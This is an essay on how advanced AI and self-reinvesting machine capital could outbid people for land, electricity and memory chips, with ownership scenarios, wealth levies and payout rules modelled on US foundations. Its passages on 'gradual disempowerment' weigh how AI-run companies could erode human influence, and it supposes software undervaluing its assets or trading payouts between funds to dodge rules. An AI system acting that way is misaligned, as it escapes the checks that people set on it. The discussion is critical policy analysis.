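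Each kind of entity has a subsistence level, the amount that each member must absorb for their numbers to hold steady. For people, this is the cost of living. In Korinek's simplest example, people and machines do the same work and share a resource in fixed supply, such as land:

*Y* = *T*^α × (*A*ₕ*L*ₕ + *A*ₘ*L*ₘ)^(1 − α)

*Y* is output and *T* is the amount of land. *L*ₕ and *L*ₘ are the numbers of people and machines, *A*ₕ and *A*ₘ are the amounts of work each person and each machine does, and α is the share of output landowners receive as rent.

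Machines multiply as long as one more of them earns more than its upkeep. Each new machine has less land to work with, so it earns less than the last, and if machines own no land, their numbers stop growing once they earn only their upkeep. A person can't earn more than machines charge for the same work, so

wage = upkeep of a machine × (*A*ₕ ÷ *A*ₘ)

This wage is below the cost of living if machines do more work per unit of upkeep than people do. But people may also own land, so their income falls below the cost of living only when

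wage + rent received < cost of living

Suppose 100 people share 1,600 units of land, and landowners receive half of all output. A machine does as much work as a person but takes 0.5 units of output a year to run, while a person needs 1 unit a year to live.

| | No machines | Machines, and people own the land | Machines own the land and reinvest the rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0 | 1,500 | about 6,400 |
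| Output | 400 | 1,600 | about 3,200 |
| Wage per person | 2 | 0.5 | about 0.25 |
| Rent per person | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Income per person | 4 | 8.5 | about 0.25 |

In the last column, output is eight times what it was without machines, but people earn a quarter of what they need. In the middle column, nobody could live on wages alone, but people are on average twice as rich as before because land rents have quadrupled. Anyone without land would have only 0.5.

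*The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019) gives a rule for poor countries under which the population shrinks in proportion to any shortfall below subsistence. At an income of 0.25, the population would fall by about three-quarters in a single period. The rule leaves out savings, charity and taxes. The population could also fall without starvation, since many people might decide they couldn't afford a home large enough for children.

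Korinek also states what he calls an "Iron Law". If machines keep improving, people's wages and numbers fall toward zero unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- people keep all the income from the fixed resources, and machines get only their upkeep
- machines have no use for any of the fixed resources that go into what people consume
- machines need something that only human labour can help to make.

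Machines already use electricity and land, so the second condition seems the least likely to hold. The third condition probably holds today, because people still build and repair chip factories, but it would weaken as automation spread. Self-reinvesting capital with no beneficial owner would violate the first condition as soon as it bought land.

Korinek compares people to horses, which lived alongside farmers for centuries until tractors replaced them in the fields. Horses and mules had eaten the crops from roughly a quarter of American farmland, and much of that land was then used to feed people. But horses never owned the land, so the comparison fits people who have only their labour to sell much better than it fits landowners.

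Korinek also tried to measure how much spending goes to machines now. In the US accounts for 2018, investment made up 18 percent of spending and household consumption 68 percent. He considers the 18 percent a severe underestimate of the machines' share, because companies record much of what machines use as running costs. But investment also includes new houses, which inflates the figure.

### When cheap goods make land dearer

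The machines Korinek describes compete directly with people for land. Automation can also raise land prices when only people buy land, because cheaper goods may leave them with more to spend on it. In *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, Song (2026) shows that lower prices for automated goods have this effect only if total spending on those goods falls.

In Song's model, people own a basic resource, which they can consume directly or turn into automated goods. They also own something in fixed supply, such as land. The rule is

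*pS* = (β ÷ γ) × (*M* − *qX*)

The left side is total spending on land, its rent *p* times its quantity *S*. *M* is the total amount of the basic resource, and *qX* is spending on automated goods, their price times their quantity. β ÷ γ is the weight people give to land relative to the basic resource. The amount people don't spend on automated goods therefore determines the rent.

Suppose people give automated goods and land the same weight, and each person owns 10 units of the resource and one plot of land. The rent on a plot is then 10 minus what each person spends on automated goods. Suppose automation then makes those goods 100,000 times cheaper. The table shows two of Song's cases.

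| Per person, before and after | Extra goods lose value quickly | Extra goods lose value slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an automated good | 10 → 0.0001 | 10 → 0.0001 |
| Automated goods bought | 0.72 → 877 | 0.62 → about 99,500 |
| Spending on them | 7.22 → 0.09 | 6.23 → 9.95 |
| Rent on a plot | 2.78 → 9.91 | 3.77 → 0.05 |

In the first case, people soon have nearly all the automated goods they want, so they spend the savings on land and other things, and the rent rises by 7.13. In the second, they buy so many more automated goods that their total spending on them rises, and the rent falls by 3.72.

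Whether automation raises or lowers the rent depends on how fast extra goods lose their value. The rent rises if doubling a person's supply cuts the value of the next unit by more than half, falls if the cut is smaller, and stays the same if it is exactly half. Clean laundry probably loses value fast enough to raise the rent, since few people want more washing once their clothes are clean. Everyone in the example owns a plot, so a higher rent costs them nothing overall, but a tenant would lose.

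Song's model fits furniture better than computing because it assumes that making automated goods takes no land, whereas data centres need both sites and electricity. Self-reinvesting software would always add to demand for computing, which seems to put it in the second group, where rents fall. But if making automated goods used up the scarce input, higher demand for them could raise that input's price. Song also notes that the model's result can change if higher rents lead people to build more.

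An extension of the model simulates the income from owning chips. In one simulation, demand for automated goods is fixed, and this income falls from 64.28 to almost nothing as better technology gets more out of the same stock of chips. In another, a hard limit on total computing still restricts how much people can use, and the income rises from 445.50 to 606.53. A fixed supply of chips therefore keeps them expensive only if demand stays high enough to use their full capacity.

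### Electricity

People still direct the build-out of data centres and own the companies that pay for it. Current shortages are therefore evidence of how large buyers can outbid households, not of an economy running without human decisions.

The clearest case is PJM, which runs the power grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, DC. PJM pays power stations in advance to promise to be available when demand peaks. For the year starting in June 2024, the auction price was $28.92 a day for each megawatt, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The price was $269.92 in the next auction and $325, the highest the rules allowed, in the July 2026 auction. Power Magazine reports that without the limit, the July 2026 price would have been $554.72 and the total charge about $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion.

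PJM's independent market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of that $16.4 billion to data centres, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Divided evenly among the roughly 67 million people in the region, the $6.3 billion would be about $94 each, though businesses pay part of it. The monitor attributes 46 percent of the total cost of the last four auctions, or $29.4 billion, to data centres.

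Much of this money pays for capacity to serve data centres that don't exist yet, because PJM buys capacity according to its forecast of demand. In the December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centres was for unbuilt ones, Utility Dive reported. Households can therefore pay for capacity to serve a planned data centre even if the company later cancels it. In November 2026, state consumer advocates and the monitor urged PJM to postpone its next auction until it had taken data centres out of the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

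Data centres caused only part of the increase. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) attributes about half of the first big jump to growing demand, mostly from data centres, and the rest to changes such as new auction rules and power station closures. A data centre trade group paid for the study, which makes the share it attributes to demand more credible. Capacity is also only part of the cost of power. PJM's total wholesale costs had risen 46 percent to $56.7 billion by August 2026, but the monitor attributed 9 percent of the total to data centres, according to *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026).

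High prices should attract new power stations but have attracted few so far. New plants and upgrades added only 525 megawatts in the July auction, and PJM fell 6,831 megawatts short of its target. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (State of New Jersey, 2026) finds that investors hesitate because nobody knows how much data centres will grow or how PJM will change its rules. PJM says the price limit may also discourage investors, so a rule that protects households now could prolong the shortage. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM proposed an extra auction in August to buy more supply.

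### When more demand lowers the price

A new data centre can lower its neighbours' electricity prices or raise them, depending on how much the utility spends to serve it. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on a grid that delivers a billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours a year. If serving it adds $10 million to the utility's annual costs, the average price falls to 8.8 cents because the data centre helps pay for existing wires, but if it adds $40 million, the average rises to 11.2 cents.

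Several studies found little sign that data centres raise households' electricity rates. Beer and colleagues cite research in which Texas and Virginia had the largest growth in demand and the smallest increases in rates, while California and New York had the largest increases even though demand fell. An earlier study by their firm found that Amazon data centres paid, on average, $3.4 million more per site than they cost to serve. In Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, the firm found no sign that households had been paying data centres' costs. But a working paper from Georgia Tech found a small average rise in rates after a county's first data centre arrived.

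The comparison between states is weak evidence that data centres lower rates, because companies like to build where power is cheap and plentiful, and low rates may have attracted the data centres. Beer and colleagues acknowledge that there are few studies, many of which show only correlation, and that most look at the past. A large new customer can benefit a grid with spare capacity, but we can infer little from that about a grid that has run short. A study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found the same favourable pattern as the state comparison everywhere except in PJM.

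### Memory chips

Memory is scarce worldwide, and no regulator limits its price. By late 2025, demand from AI data centres had exceeded supply, according to *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), an analysis by the market research firm IDC. Manufacturers then turned to high-bandwidth memory, an advanced type that AI systems use heavily. At a Hong Kong computer centre, the price of 16 gigabytes of ordinary memory rose from HK$300–400 to HK$1,500, according to *AI keeps consumer prices high in ‘RAMaggedon’ chip crunch* (2026). A shop manager there said his business had halved.

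Makers of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, took in nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, that was 369 percent more than a year earlier, while shipments grew only about 4 percent. Average revenue per unit therefore rose about 4.5-fold, though some of that probably reflects the switch to more expensive kinds of memory.

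Revenue from computer sales can rise even when buyers get fewer machines. In February, IDC (2026) forecast that PC makers would sell 11.3 percent fewer machines during the year but earn 1.6 percent more. By December, according to Faisal (2026) in *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More*, IDC expected unit sales to fall 13.9 percent for PCs and 14 percent for phones, to 1.09 billion phones. It estimated that AI orders and multi-year contracts were taking about half of all memory capacity.

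People who buy cheap phones are losing the most. IDC expected the average price of a phone to rise 14 percent in 2026 to $523, and warned that phones under $100, a market of 171 million a year, would become "permanently uneconomical" (Lamba, 2026, *Smartphone market set for biggest-ever decline in 2026 on memory price surge*). A few extra dollars for memory can wipe out the thin profit on such a phone. IDC forecast that shipments would fall 20.6 percent in the Middle East and Africa, where cheap phones dominate, twice the fall it expected in China (Circuits Assembly, *Smartphone shipments to fall 13% in 2026 on memory shortage*). The extra dollars matter little to buyers of Apple's folding phones, of which IDC expects the company to ship more than 17 million by 2027 at an average of over $2,550 each.

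Many people who would have bought a new phone will keep their old one for another year, so fewer people will go without a phone than the fall in sales suggests. Some will use their old phone to reach AI services that run on the memory they were outbid for. IDC also said in May that the shortage was still the main cause of the fall, but no longer the only one.

Unlike the supply of land, the supply of memory chips can grow, but forecasts differ on how soon it will. In February, IDC expected supply to stabilize by mid-2027 and phone sales to recover slightly that year. By December, it forecast that phone sales would fall a further 12.6 percent in 2027 and that the shortage would not ease until late 2028. Samsung's finance chief also expects shortages through 2028. New factories should eventually bring prices down, unless AI companies have already contracted to buy the output.

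### Land

There is much less evidence that machines are taking land from people. Korinek listed rising land prices in Silicon Valley as consistent with the growth of artificially intelligent agents. But well-paid engineers want houses there and local rules restrict building, so prices could have risen just as much without any demand from machines.

Land behaves like Song's fixed good in one respect. Economists Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger studied house prices in 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2012 and found that rising land prices, rather than rising construction costs, explained about 80 percent of the increase since the Second World War. As people got richer and manufactured goods got cheaper, they spent more of their money competing for places to live.

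Data centres occupy little land, but generating their electricity could require a lot more. PJM expects that data centres' demand could grow by 70 gigawatts by 2038. Meeting all of that growth with solar farms would take about 280 gigawatts of panels, assuming they produced a quarter of their maximum output on average. At six acres a megawatt, the panels would cover about 2,600 square miles, which is slightly more than Delaware and about 0.7 percent of PJM's territory. Gas or nuclear plants would need far less land.

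Farmers near a large substation might notice the competition for land, but most households would not. That could change if a fully automated economy doubled in size every year, as Binder predicts. If its land use grew at the same rate, it would expand from 0.7 percent of the region to all of it in a little over seven years.

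## What people receive under different patterns of ownership

Households can keep buying electricity, phones and land only if their incomes keep up with the machines' bids. If wages nearly disappear, most of that income has to come from capital, so what households can buy depends on who owns the capital and whether it ever pays out.

### One economy with four kinds of owner

A hypothetical economy of 100 people produces 100 units a year, each worth $250,000, so output per person is nearly three times the present US level. Everyone does a little work for the same pay, and wages total 5 units, or $12,500 each. The other 95 units are income from capital, which here includes land and power stations. Replacing worn-out machines takes 20 of those, leaving 75 to spend or reinvest. Food, a room and electricity cost each person $10,000 a year.

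The table assumes that people with equal shares would spend 60 of the 75, and that a single owner would spend 30.

| Units per year | People own equal shares | One person owns everything | People own shares, software keeps the earnings | No person owns the capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Payouts | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Goods and services for people | 65 | 35 | 5 | 5 |
| New and replacement machines | 35 | 65 | 95 | 95 |
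| What a typical person can spend | $162,500 | $12,500 | $12,500 | $12,500 |

If everyone owns an equal share, everyone can buy, so companies make homes, meals, medical care and holidays. The first services to close are ones that people no longer need, such as commuter trains and business hotels. But if a woman sells her shares and spends the money, her income drops to $12,500 a year, and with so little paid work she has almost no way to earn the shares back. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* calls a policy of giving people their own assets "universal basic capital". It also suggests that a government paying a basic income might restrict borrowing against future payments. Shares would probably need a similar rule.

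**One owner.** The owner has about $7.5 million a year to spend, so companies make whatever she likes, plus cheap basics for the other 99 people, who have $2,500 each after food and rent. The first services those people lose are ones that require a large payment at once, such as dental work, and ones that need many customers. For example, a bus route that costs $150,000 a year can run if 100 people pay $1,500 each. People with $2,500 to spare won't pay that, and the owner has a car, so the route shuts down.

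When people are **owners in name** only, their shares gain value on paper as the machines multiply, but they have only their wages to spend. One person can sell shares to another, but the buyer pays out of her own wages, so people as a group can't spend more than their total wages of 5 units until the software pays a dividend or buys back shares. People too old to work suffer first because they have no wages, so businesses that serve them, such as care homes and cruise lines, are among the first to close.

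As in the steel-and-robot loop, this could still benefit people if they eventually got a payout. If the machines are worth 300 units and their returns hold up, reinvesting all 75 each year raises output to about 930 units after ten years. Paying out 60 percent of that would give people about 560 units a year, compared with about 98 if they had taken 60 percent of output from the start.

**No owner.** The figures for the first year are the same, but nobody has a right to demand a payout later. The software orders chips, mines and power stations, and its bids can raise the price of everything that uses the same inputs. If the price of basics rises by a quarter, they use up the whole $12,500. People first lose services that need a lot of electricity, computing or land, such as hospital scans and large heated homes. They could keep buying haircuts and singing lessons for longer because these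 mostly use people's time, though the people who provide them still need to buy food.

A small share of output can still be a good income. If labour's share falls from 60 percent to 5 percent, total wages stay the same if output grows twelvefold. People in the example are worse off because output has grown less than threefold.

### When machines no longer need workers

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think labour's share of income could fall toward zero. Their *Capital in the 22nd Century* starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

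They think Piketty was wrong about the past. A worker can use only so many tools, so as owners accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. Capital's share of income in rich countries therefore stayed between about 20 and 40 percent. They compare the owners of capital to people who own all the oases in a desert. Each owner gains by digging another oasis, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that their total income falls.

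If robots could do every job, adding more would stay useful however many there were, because they wouldn't need workers to operate them. Capital's share of income would then rise toward 100 percent, and people's incomes would depend almost entirely on what they owned. Some people might still work, even for high pay, because this outcome requires only that every product has a good machine-made substitute.

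Americans own very unequal amounts of stock. The table divides the 60 units of payouts from the first case in proportion to US households' stockholdings in 2023.

| People in the example | Share of household stockholdings | Payout per person |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1 | 54% | $8.1 million |
| Next 9 | 39% | $650,000 |
| Next 40 | 6% | $22,500 |
| Other 50 | 1% | $3,000 |

Half the population would get less from their shares than from their small wages. Many own part of a house, but houses don't help make robots. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income, which is 0 when everyone receives the same amount and 1 when one person receives everything, might reach 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

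They expect the gap to keep widening after that. Wealthy investors can buy into private companies that small savers can't, and private companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import equipment that makes their plentiful labour more productive. Selling minerals would be a weak replacement, since natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income and foreigners own many of them.

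Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a related argument that if everyone has equally good AI investment advice, everyone gets the same return, and the rich stay ahead by the same proportion. That also requires everyone to save at the same rate.

### Albrecht's objections

The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could raise capital's share a great deal but doubts that it would reach 100 percent. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, says this could happen in only two ways. Machines might be perfect substitutes for people, with no task left at which people have even a relative advantage. Or capital might grow without limit, which requires that, however many machines already exist,

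return on the next machine > depreciation + the return savers require

Depreciation is the value a machine loses each year, and for AI hardware most of that loss comes from newer models. If a chip loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want a 3 percent return, the next chip has to earn 33 percent of its price every year. If the return falls below that, for example because land runs short, accumulation stops, and capital's share might settle at 70 or 80 percent. This matters a lot to people who own nothing, because each worker in the example would earn $62,500 if capital's share were 75 percent instead of 95.

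Depreciation may be less of a limit than this suggests. The progress that makes last year's chip nearly worthless also lets the same money buy a better one, so machines can keep doing more work even while their owners lose heavily on each generation. Self-reinvesting software would also face a hurdle of 30 percent instead of 33.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi objects that Albrecht asks how easily machines replace workers in a scenario that assumes they already have. The objection is fair for the scenario's end point, but Albrecht is mainly interested in the decades before it, when most people would still live on wages.

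Albrecht also objects to Trammell and Patel's remedy, a global tax on capital, because workers may end up bearing it. If savers insist on a 4 percent return after tax and the government takes half of all returns, machines have to earn 8 percent before tax. Nobody builds the ones that would have earned 5 or 6 percent, so workers have less equipment, produce less and earn less.

This objection is strong while wages are most of people's income, but weak when they are 5 percent of output. In the example, cutting wages by a tenth would reduce people's combined income by half a unit, while raising 5 units in tax and sharing them equally would double a typical person's income in the last three cases. Software with a rule to reinvest also wouldn't respond to the tax as savers do, by spending money on themselves instead of investing it.

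Albrecht mentions differences in investment returns as a separate issue but makes no argument about them. His objections therefore don't rebut the claim that the rich would pull further ahead because they earn higher returns.

### Aristocrats and index funds

Zvi's more basic objection to Trammell and Patel is that they assume people will go on owning most of the capital. The AI researcher Beren Millidge had already argued against that assumption in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most of the capital in Europe and ran its governments. They seemed ideally placed to own the railways and factories too, but within 100 to 200 years they were minor figures in most industrial countries, often without violence.

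Millidge thinks landlords lost their position partly because the valuable kind of capital changed from land to factories, a business they didn't understand. A landlord knew what a field was worth to a farmer, so he could take nearly all the farmer's surplus as rent, but he had no idea what it was worth to a mill owner. If farmers would pay £100 for the field and a mill would earn £1,000 there, competition among landlords might set the rent at £120, and the mill owner would keep the remaining £880. Owners of today's companies might similarly fail to see what computing power or land is worth to an AI business.

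Millidge argues that even a small leak of this kind would eventually end the old owners' dominance. If 1 percent of their share passes to newcomers in each round of growth, the newcomers own half of everything after 69 rounds. But the timing depends heavily on whether newcomers get part of the old owners' whole share or only part of their gains, and on how large that part is. If wealth grows 10 percent a year, newcomers need about 760 years to own half if they get 1 percent of the old owners' gains, and about 15 years if they get half the gains. He thinks incumbents probably capture less than half of new value today, which would put the time nearer 15 years.

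The historical comparison is incomplete, though, because the aristocrats lost out to other people, who had children, hired servants and bought pianos. For wealth to pass from people to software, the software would need a way to keep what it earned, such as a company with no human owner. Otherwise, the gains would go to whoever owned the new AI businesses, and people as a whole would lose nothing.

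The obvious defence is to own a little of everything. An aristocrat who had mortgaged his estate and bought shares in every canal, mill and railway would have done well. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the same objection to *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper that makes a broader case for Millidge's conclusion. It calls the paper's economic argument "unconvincing as stated", because some people will still own capital and superhuman AI can invest the income for them.

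Ordinary index funds hold only listed companies, and much of the growth may happen in private ones. Suppose private companies start with 19 percent of corporate capital and grow 30 percent a year for ten years, while listed companies grow 10 percent a year. Private companies would then hold 55 percent. Someone who held only the index would be 2.6 times as rich, but her share of corporate capital would have fallen by nearly half. In practice the loss would probably be smaller, because successful private companies often list their shares and listed companies own stakes in private ones. Millidge adds that new businesses in a boom often need little outside money, so investors get few chances to buy in.

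Broad holdings therefore protect their owners well against poverty, but less well against a shrinking share of the total. They also don't guarantee a payout. Millidge points out that shareholders already have little practical control over managers, who know far more about the business, and he expects shareholders to have even less control over AI managers. That would lead to the third case in the example, in which people own shares but software decides what to do with the earnings.

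Millidge thinks most people could live far better than they do now for decades, or even centuries, while their share of the economy shrinks toward zero.

### From spending to political weight

In the example, people buy 65 of every 100 units when they own equal shares of the capital, and 5 when no person owns it. In the second case, a company that designed products for people would be aiming at a twentieth of the market. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that changes like this could cause people to lose their influence over society without AI suddenly seizing power.

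The paper argues that people have influence now partly because they vote and choose what to buy, and partly because companies and governments can't run without them. An employer who needs nurses has to offer wages and conditions that nurses will accept. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. These pressures work even on employers and rulers who don't care about anyone's welfare.

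AI could weaken all of them at once. As machines take over the work, wages fall, and households account for less of companies' sales. Companies earn more by serving other buyers, and competition pushes them to hand decisions to software, as in Critch's Production Web. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has more reason to please them than voters who pay little tax. The companies can then press for cheaper electricity or lighter rules, which further increases their share of the economy, and households have less money to resist them.

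One of the paper's authors adds, in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, that governments also depend on people because people do the state's thinking, serve as its police and soldiers, and can revolt. He expects each of these sources of dependence to fade at about the same time as labour's share.

The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, but with rich people in charge instead of software. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely worst case. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites gave up some wealth and power partly because strikes and riots threatened their lives and factories. They also benefited from schools and hospitals, which gave them healthy, skilled workers. If robots ran the factories, strikes would not stop production, and the owners might no longer support public education, healthcare, pensions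 and unemployment insurance. People in the one-owner case could therefore lose public services as well as their dentist and their bus.

Carvalho describes how ownership might become that concentrated. Governments competing with rival countries exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and privacy, help finance them, and give them state security. The companies then buy up their suppliers and squeeze their customers. If a business replaces clerks who cost $40 million a year with an AI service that costs $10 million, the AI company can later raise its price to nearly $40 million, because hiring and training new clerks would take years. Threatening to cut off the service would also give the company political leverage, even over foreign governments.

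This route depends on advanced AI staying expensive to develop. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model. Carvalho thought this made it more likely that advanced AI would become cheap to develop, which would leave the leading developers with much less power. Companies that sell AI applications might still become very large.

The break between rich and poor doesn't depend on any of that. Today, a family that owns a car factory sells cars to strangers and pays taxes on its profits, payroll and purchases. Carvalho imagines the family converting the factory to make robots, which grow its food, sew its clothes and build its houses. The family lives as well as before, but it no longer needs customers and has no sales to tax. Gross domestic product would fall, so official statistics would be a poor guide to how anyone lived. The family might pay for medical research and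 share the results only with its friends.

### Whether political weight follows money

Both arguments assume that people who lose economic weight also lose political weight, which is doubtful. Retired people do little paid work, yet they get large public pensions that few politicians dare to cut. Carvalho himself writes that the welfare state can't be dismantled, citing the likely political reaction to ending Social Security, the US public pension. But pensioners are unusually well protected, because the taxpayers, police and soldiers around them expect to retire one day and have retired parents. Norway is another partial counterexample, since its government earns a great deal from oil and remains democratic, though it was a democracy before it found the oil.

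Trammell and Patel think redistribution could even become easier, because governments would no longer need to let people keep large rewards to make them work hard. They also suggest that people who aren't needed for production might still be able to demand a share, because the ability to destroy things is also a source of power. Kulveit's side replies that a weapon such as an engineered virus endangers people much more than it endangers a state that runs on machines, and that the state would then have a reason to keep people few and closely watched. This is a good reply, and a threat of mass murder would be a terrible way to secure people's income in any case.

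Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding toward catastrophe with hardly any opposition. Every feedback in their account makes matters worse. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, points out that people act on what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, workers who expect to lose their jobs and influence might strike or elect a hostile government while they still have both. He borrows the image of technology as an open door that people can decide not to walk through.

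Jedlička is right that the paper gives too little room to resistance, but he doesn't estimate how strong it would be, and he expects social conflict to lead to a range of outcomes, some of them worse. Timing probably matters most. People who resist while they still earn 60 percent of income have much more bargaining power than people who wait until they earn 5 percent.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* says that human owners will keep their capital, but adds that only "a small fraction" of people would have it. This is the one-owner case, in which humans still run the economy but most people can't afford a dentist. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* similarly argues that replacing labour with AI weakens society's reasons to look after people and strengthens those who already have power.

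Zvi expects that a working democracy would redistribute a lot of wealth in such a world, and that without one, people with no capital would depend on charity. Either way, basic food, housing and electricity for everyone in the example would cost only 4 units out of 100. Zvi therefore worries more about whether anyone with power would choose to pay for them than about whether they would be affordable.

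### Production for AI systems

All four cases treat output as useful only when it reaches people. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* criticizes discussions of AI risk for usually assuming that preventing human disempowerment should be the main goal, and argues that freedom for AI systems could have moral value apart from any benefit to people. Zvi also sees no obvious reason why every human mind should have a claim to roughly equal wealth while more capable AI minds have none. If some AI systems can enjoy their lives, part of the 95 units might benefit them, much as a concert ticket benefits one of Hanson's ems.

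But nobody has shown that any AI system has experiences, and a system's purchases are no evidence that it does, since a few lines of code can follow a rule to spend every surplus on chips. Even if some systems do have experiences, buying more machines might not make their lives better. The same 95 units of hardware could run a few contented minds, a billion miserable ones or none at all, and prices would be the same in each case. Someone who cares about AI welfare therefore has as much reason as anyone to object to an economy that builds machines without checking whether they have experiences and, if so, whether those experiences are good or bad.

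## Taxes, payout rules and public ownership

In the example economy where no person owned the capital, machines absorbed 95 of every 100 units of output. A government that wanted more of the output to reach people could take a share of the machines' wealth each year, require them to pay money out, tax or limit what they buy, or own some of them itself.

### A levy on wealth

The automated fund in the earlier example started with 1 percent of all wealth and grew 8 percent a year, while people's wealth grew 5 percent. A yearly levy at rate *t* keeps its share constant if

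*t* = 1 − (1 + *h*) ÷ (1 + *a*)

where *a* is the fund's growth rate before the levy and *h* is the growth rate of people's wealth. At 8 and 5 percent, *t* is about 2.8 percent. A fund with $100 million would grow to $108 million, pay $3 million and keep $105 million. The rate looks small, but it takes three-eighths of the year's earnings.

The levy depends on honest valuations. If the software owns specialised chips that nobody else trades, it has a reason to undervalue them. Reporting four-fifths of their true value would cut the levy to 2.2 percent, and the fund would grow at 5.6 percent, again faster than people's wealth. The software would also owe money in years when it earned nothing, and might have to sell chips to pay.

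Wealth taxes on people have a discouraging history. Twelve members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had one in 1990, but only four did in 2017. Exemptions and avoidance had kept revenue low in many of the countries that had the tax.

### A payout rule

A payout rule would require the fund to give people a fixed share of its assets each year. If it paid out 5 percent of its year-end assets, its annual growth would fall from 8 percent to 2.6 percent (1.08 × 0.95 = 1.026), and its share of wealth would shrink. A fund that held half of all wealth would hold a tenth after about 95 years, or sooner if people saved some of the payouts.

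| Fund's growth before levy or payout | Growth of people's wealth | Levy that holds shares constant | Fund's growth after a 5% payout | Fund's share after the payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5% | 2.8% | 2.6% | Shrinks |
| 8% | 4% | 3.7% | 2.6% | Shrinks |
| 30% | 15% | 11.5% | 23.5% | Grows |
| 100% | 5% | 47.5% | 90% | Grows |

A fixed percentage therefore works only while returns are moderate. If people's wealth grows 5 percent a year, a 5 percent payout keeps the fund from growing faster only until the fund earns more than about 10.5 percent. If machines doubled every year, as Binder predicts, the payout would have to be nearly half the fund each year. A law could instead tie the payout rate to the gap between the fund's growth rate and that of people's wealth, but officials would have to measure that gap using the same doubtful valuations.

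### What American foundations pay out

The United States already has a payout rule for private foundations, charities that usually get their money from one family or company. Until Congress changed the law in 1969, donors got an immediate tax deduction for gifts to foundations that "merely accumulate income", in the words of the US tax agency, the IRS. The American rule lets a foundation last forever but makes it spend something every year, whereas England's Accumulations Act limited how many years a trust could save its income.

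The minimum annual payout is about 5 percent of a foundation's investment assets. According to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, a foundation that pays out too little owes a tax of 30 percent of the shortfall, and another 100 percent if it doesn't make up the difference within 90 days of a notice. A foundation that pays out more than the minimum can count the excess toward its payouts for the next five years.

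The penalties seem to work, at least eventually. Elon Musk's foundation entered 2023 with a $234 million shortfall from the year before (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2024), so it risked a tax of up to $70 million. The Musk Foundation's 2024 tax return (*Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation*) shows no shortfall left over from earlier years.

That foundation is fairly close to capital that runs itself. At the end of 2024 it held $14.7 billion, mostly in shares, and its three unpaid directors reported working a combined 2.1 hours a week. It gave away nearly $400 million in 2025 while its assets grew by more than $1 billion to about $16 billion, according to Tronco (2026), in *Elon Musk spends about an hour a week*. Five percent of $16 billion is $800 million, but foundations can make up a shortfall the following year, so the low giving in 2025 doesn't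 prove it broke the payout rule.

More than three-quarters of the money went to another nonprofit that Musk founded, which runs a school in Texas. That money may well reach people, because schools pay teachers. But two automated funds could exploit the same freedom by each paying 5 percent of its assets to the other, which would meet the minimum without any person receiving anything.

Foundations can also give to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend grants later. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Private Foundations Gave $3.2 Billion in Grants to National Donor-Advised Funds* (2024) found that foundations put $3.2 billion into such funds in 2022 and could count it toward their minimum payout. A payout rule for software would have to count money only when it reached someone who could spend it.

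Many foundations pay out little more than the minimum. In a survey by the research group Candid, about half of the 288 foundations that reported their payout rate paid between 5 and 5.4 percent in 2025, and the median has been 5 percent for five years (Sato, 2026, *Foundation giving is up—but what about the payout rate?*). Only 8 percent of the foundations that Candid contacted answered the survey. The IRS's *Domestic Private Foundations, Tax Year 2022* (2026) gives a median of 5.71 percent.

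*Many Large Private Foundations Fail to Pay Out 5% of Assets* describes an analysis in which 17 of 36 large foundations paid out, on average, less than 5 percent of their assets a year over five years. Some of them may still have followed the payout rule. If a foundation's assets grow 15 percent in a year, a payment of 5 percent of the old total is 4.3 percent of the new one.

The payout rule hasn't stopped foundations from accumulating wealth as a group. The IRS found that their assets grew three times as fast as the US economy between 1985 and 2022, after inflation, though their charitable spending grew five times as fast. About two-thirds of their revenue in 2022 came from new gifts. Some older foundations, including Ford and Mellon, have struggled to keep up with inflation, according to an article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The rule seems to limit the growth of individual foundations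 while new gifts increase the total. New automated companies could similarly increase the total wealth held by such companies, even if a payout rule limited the growth of each one.

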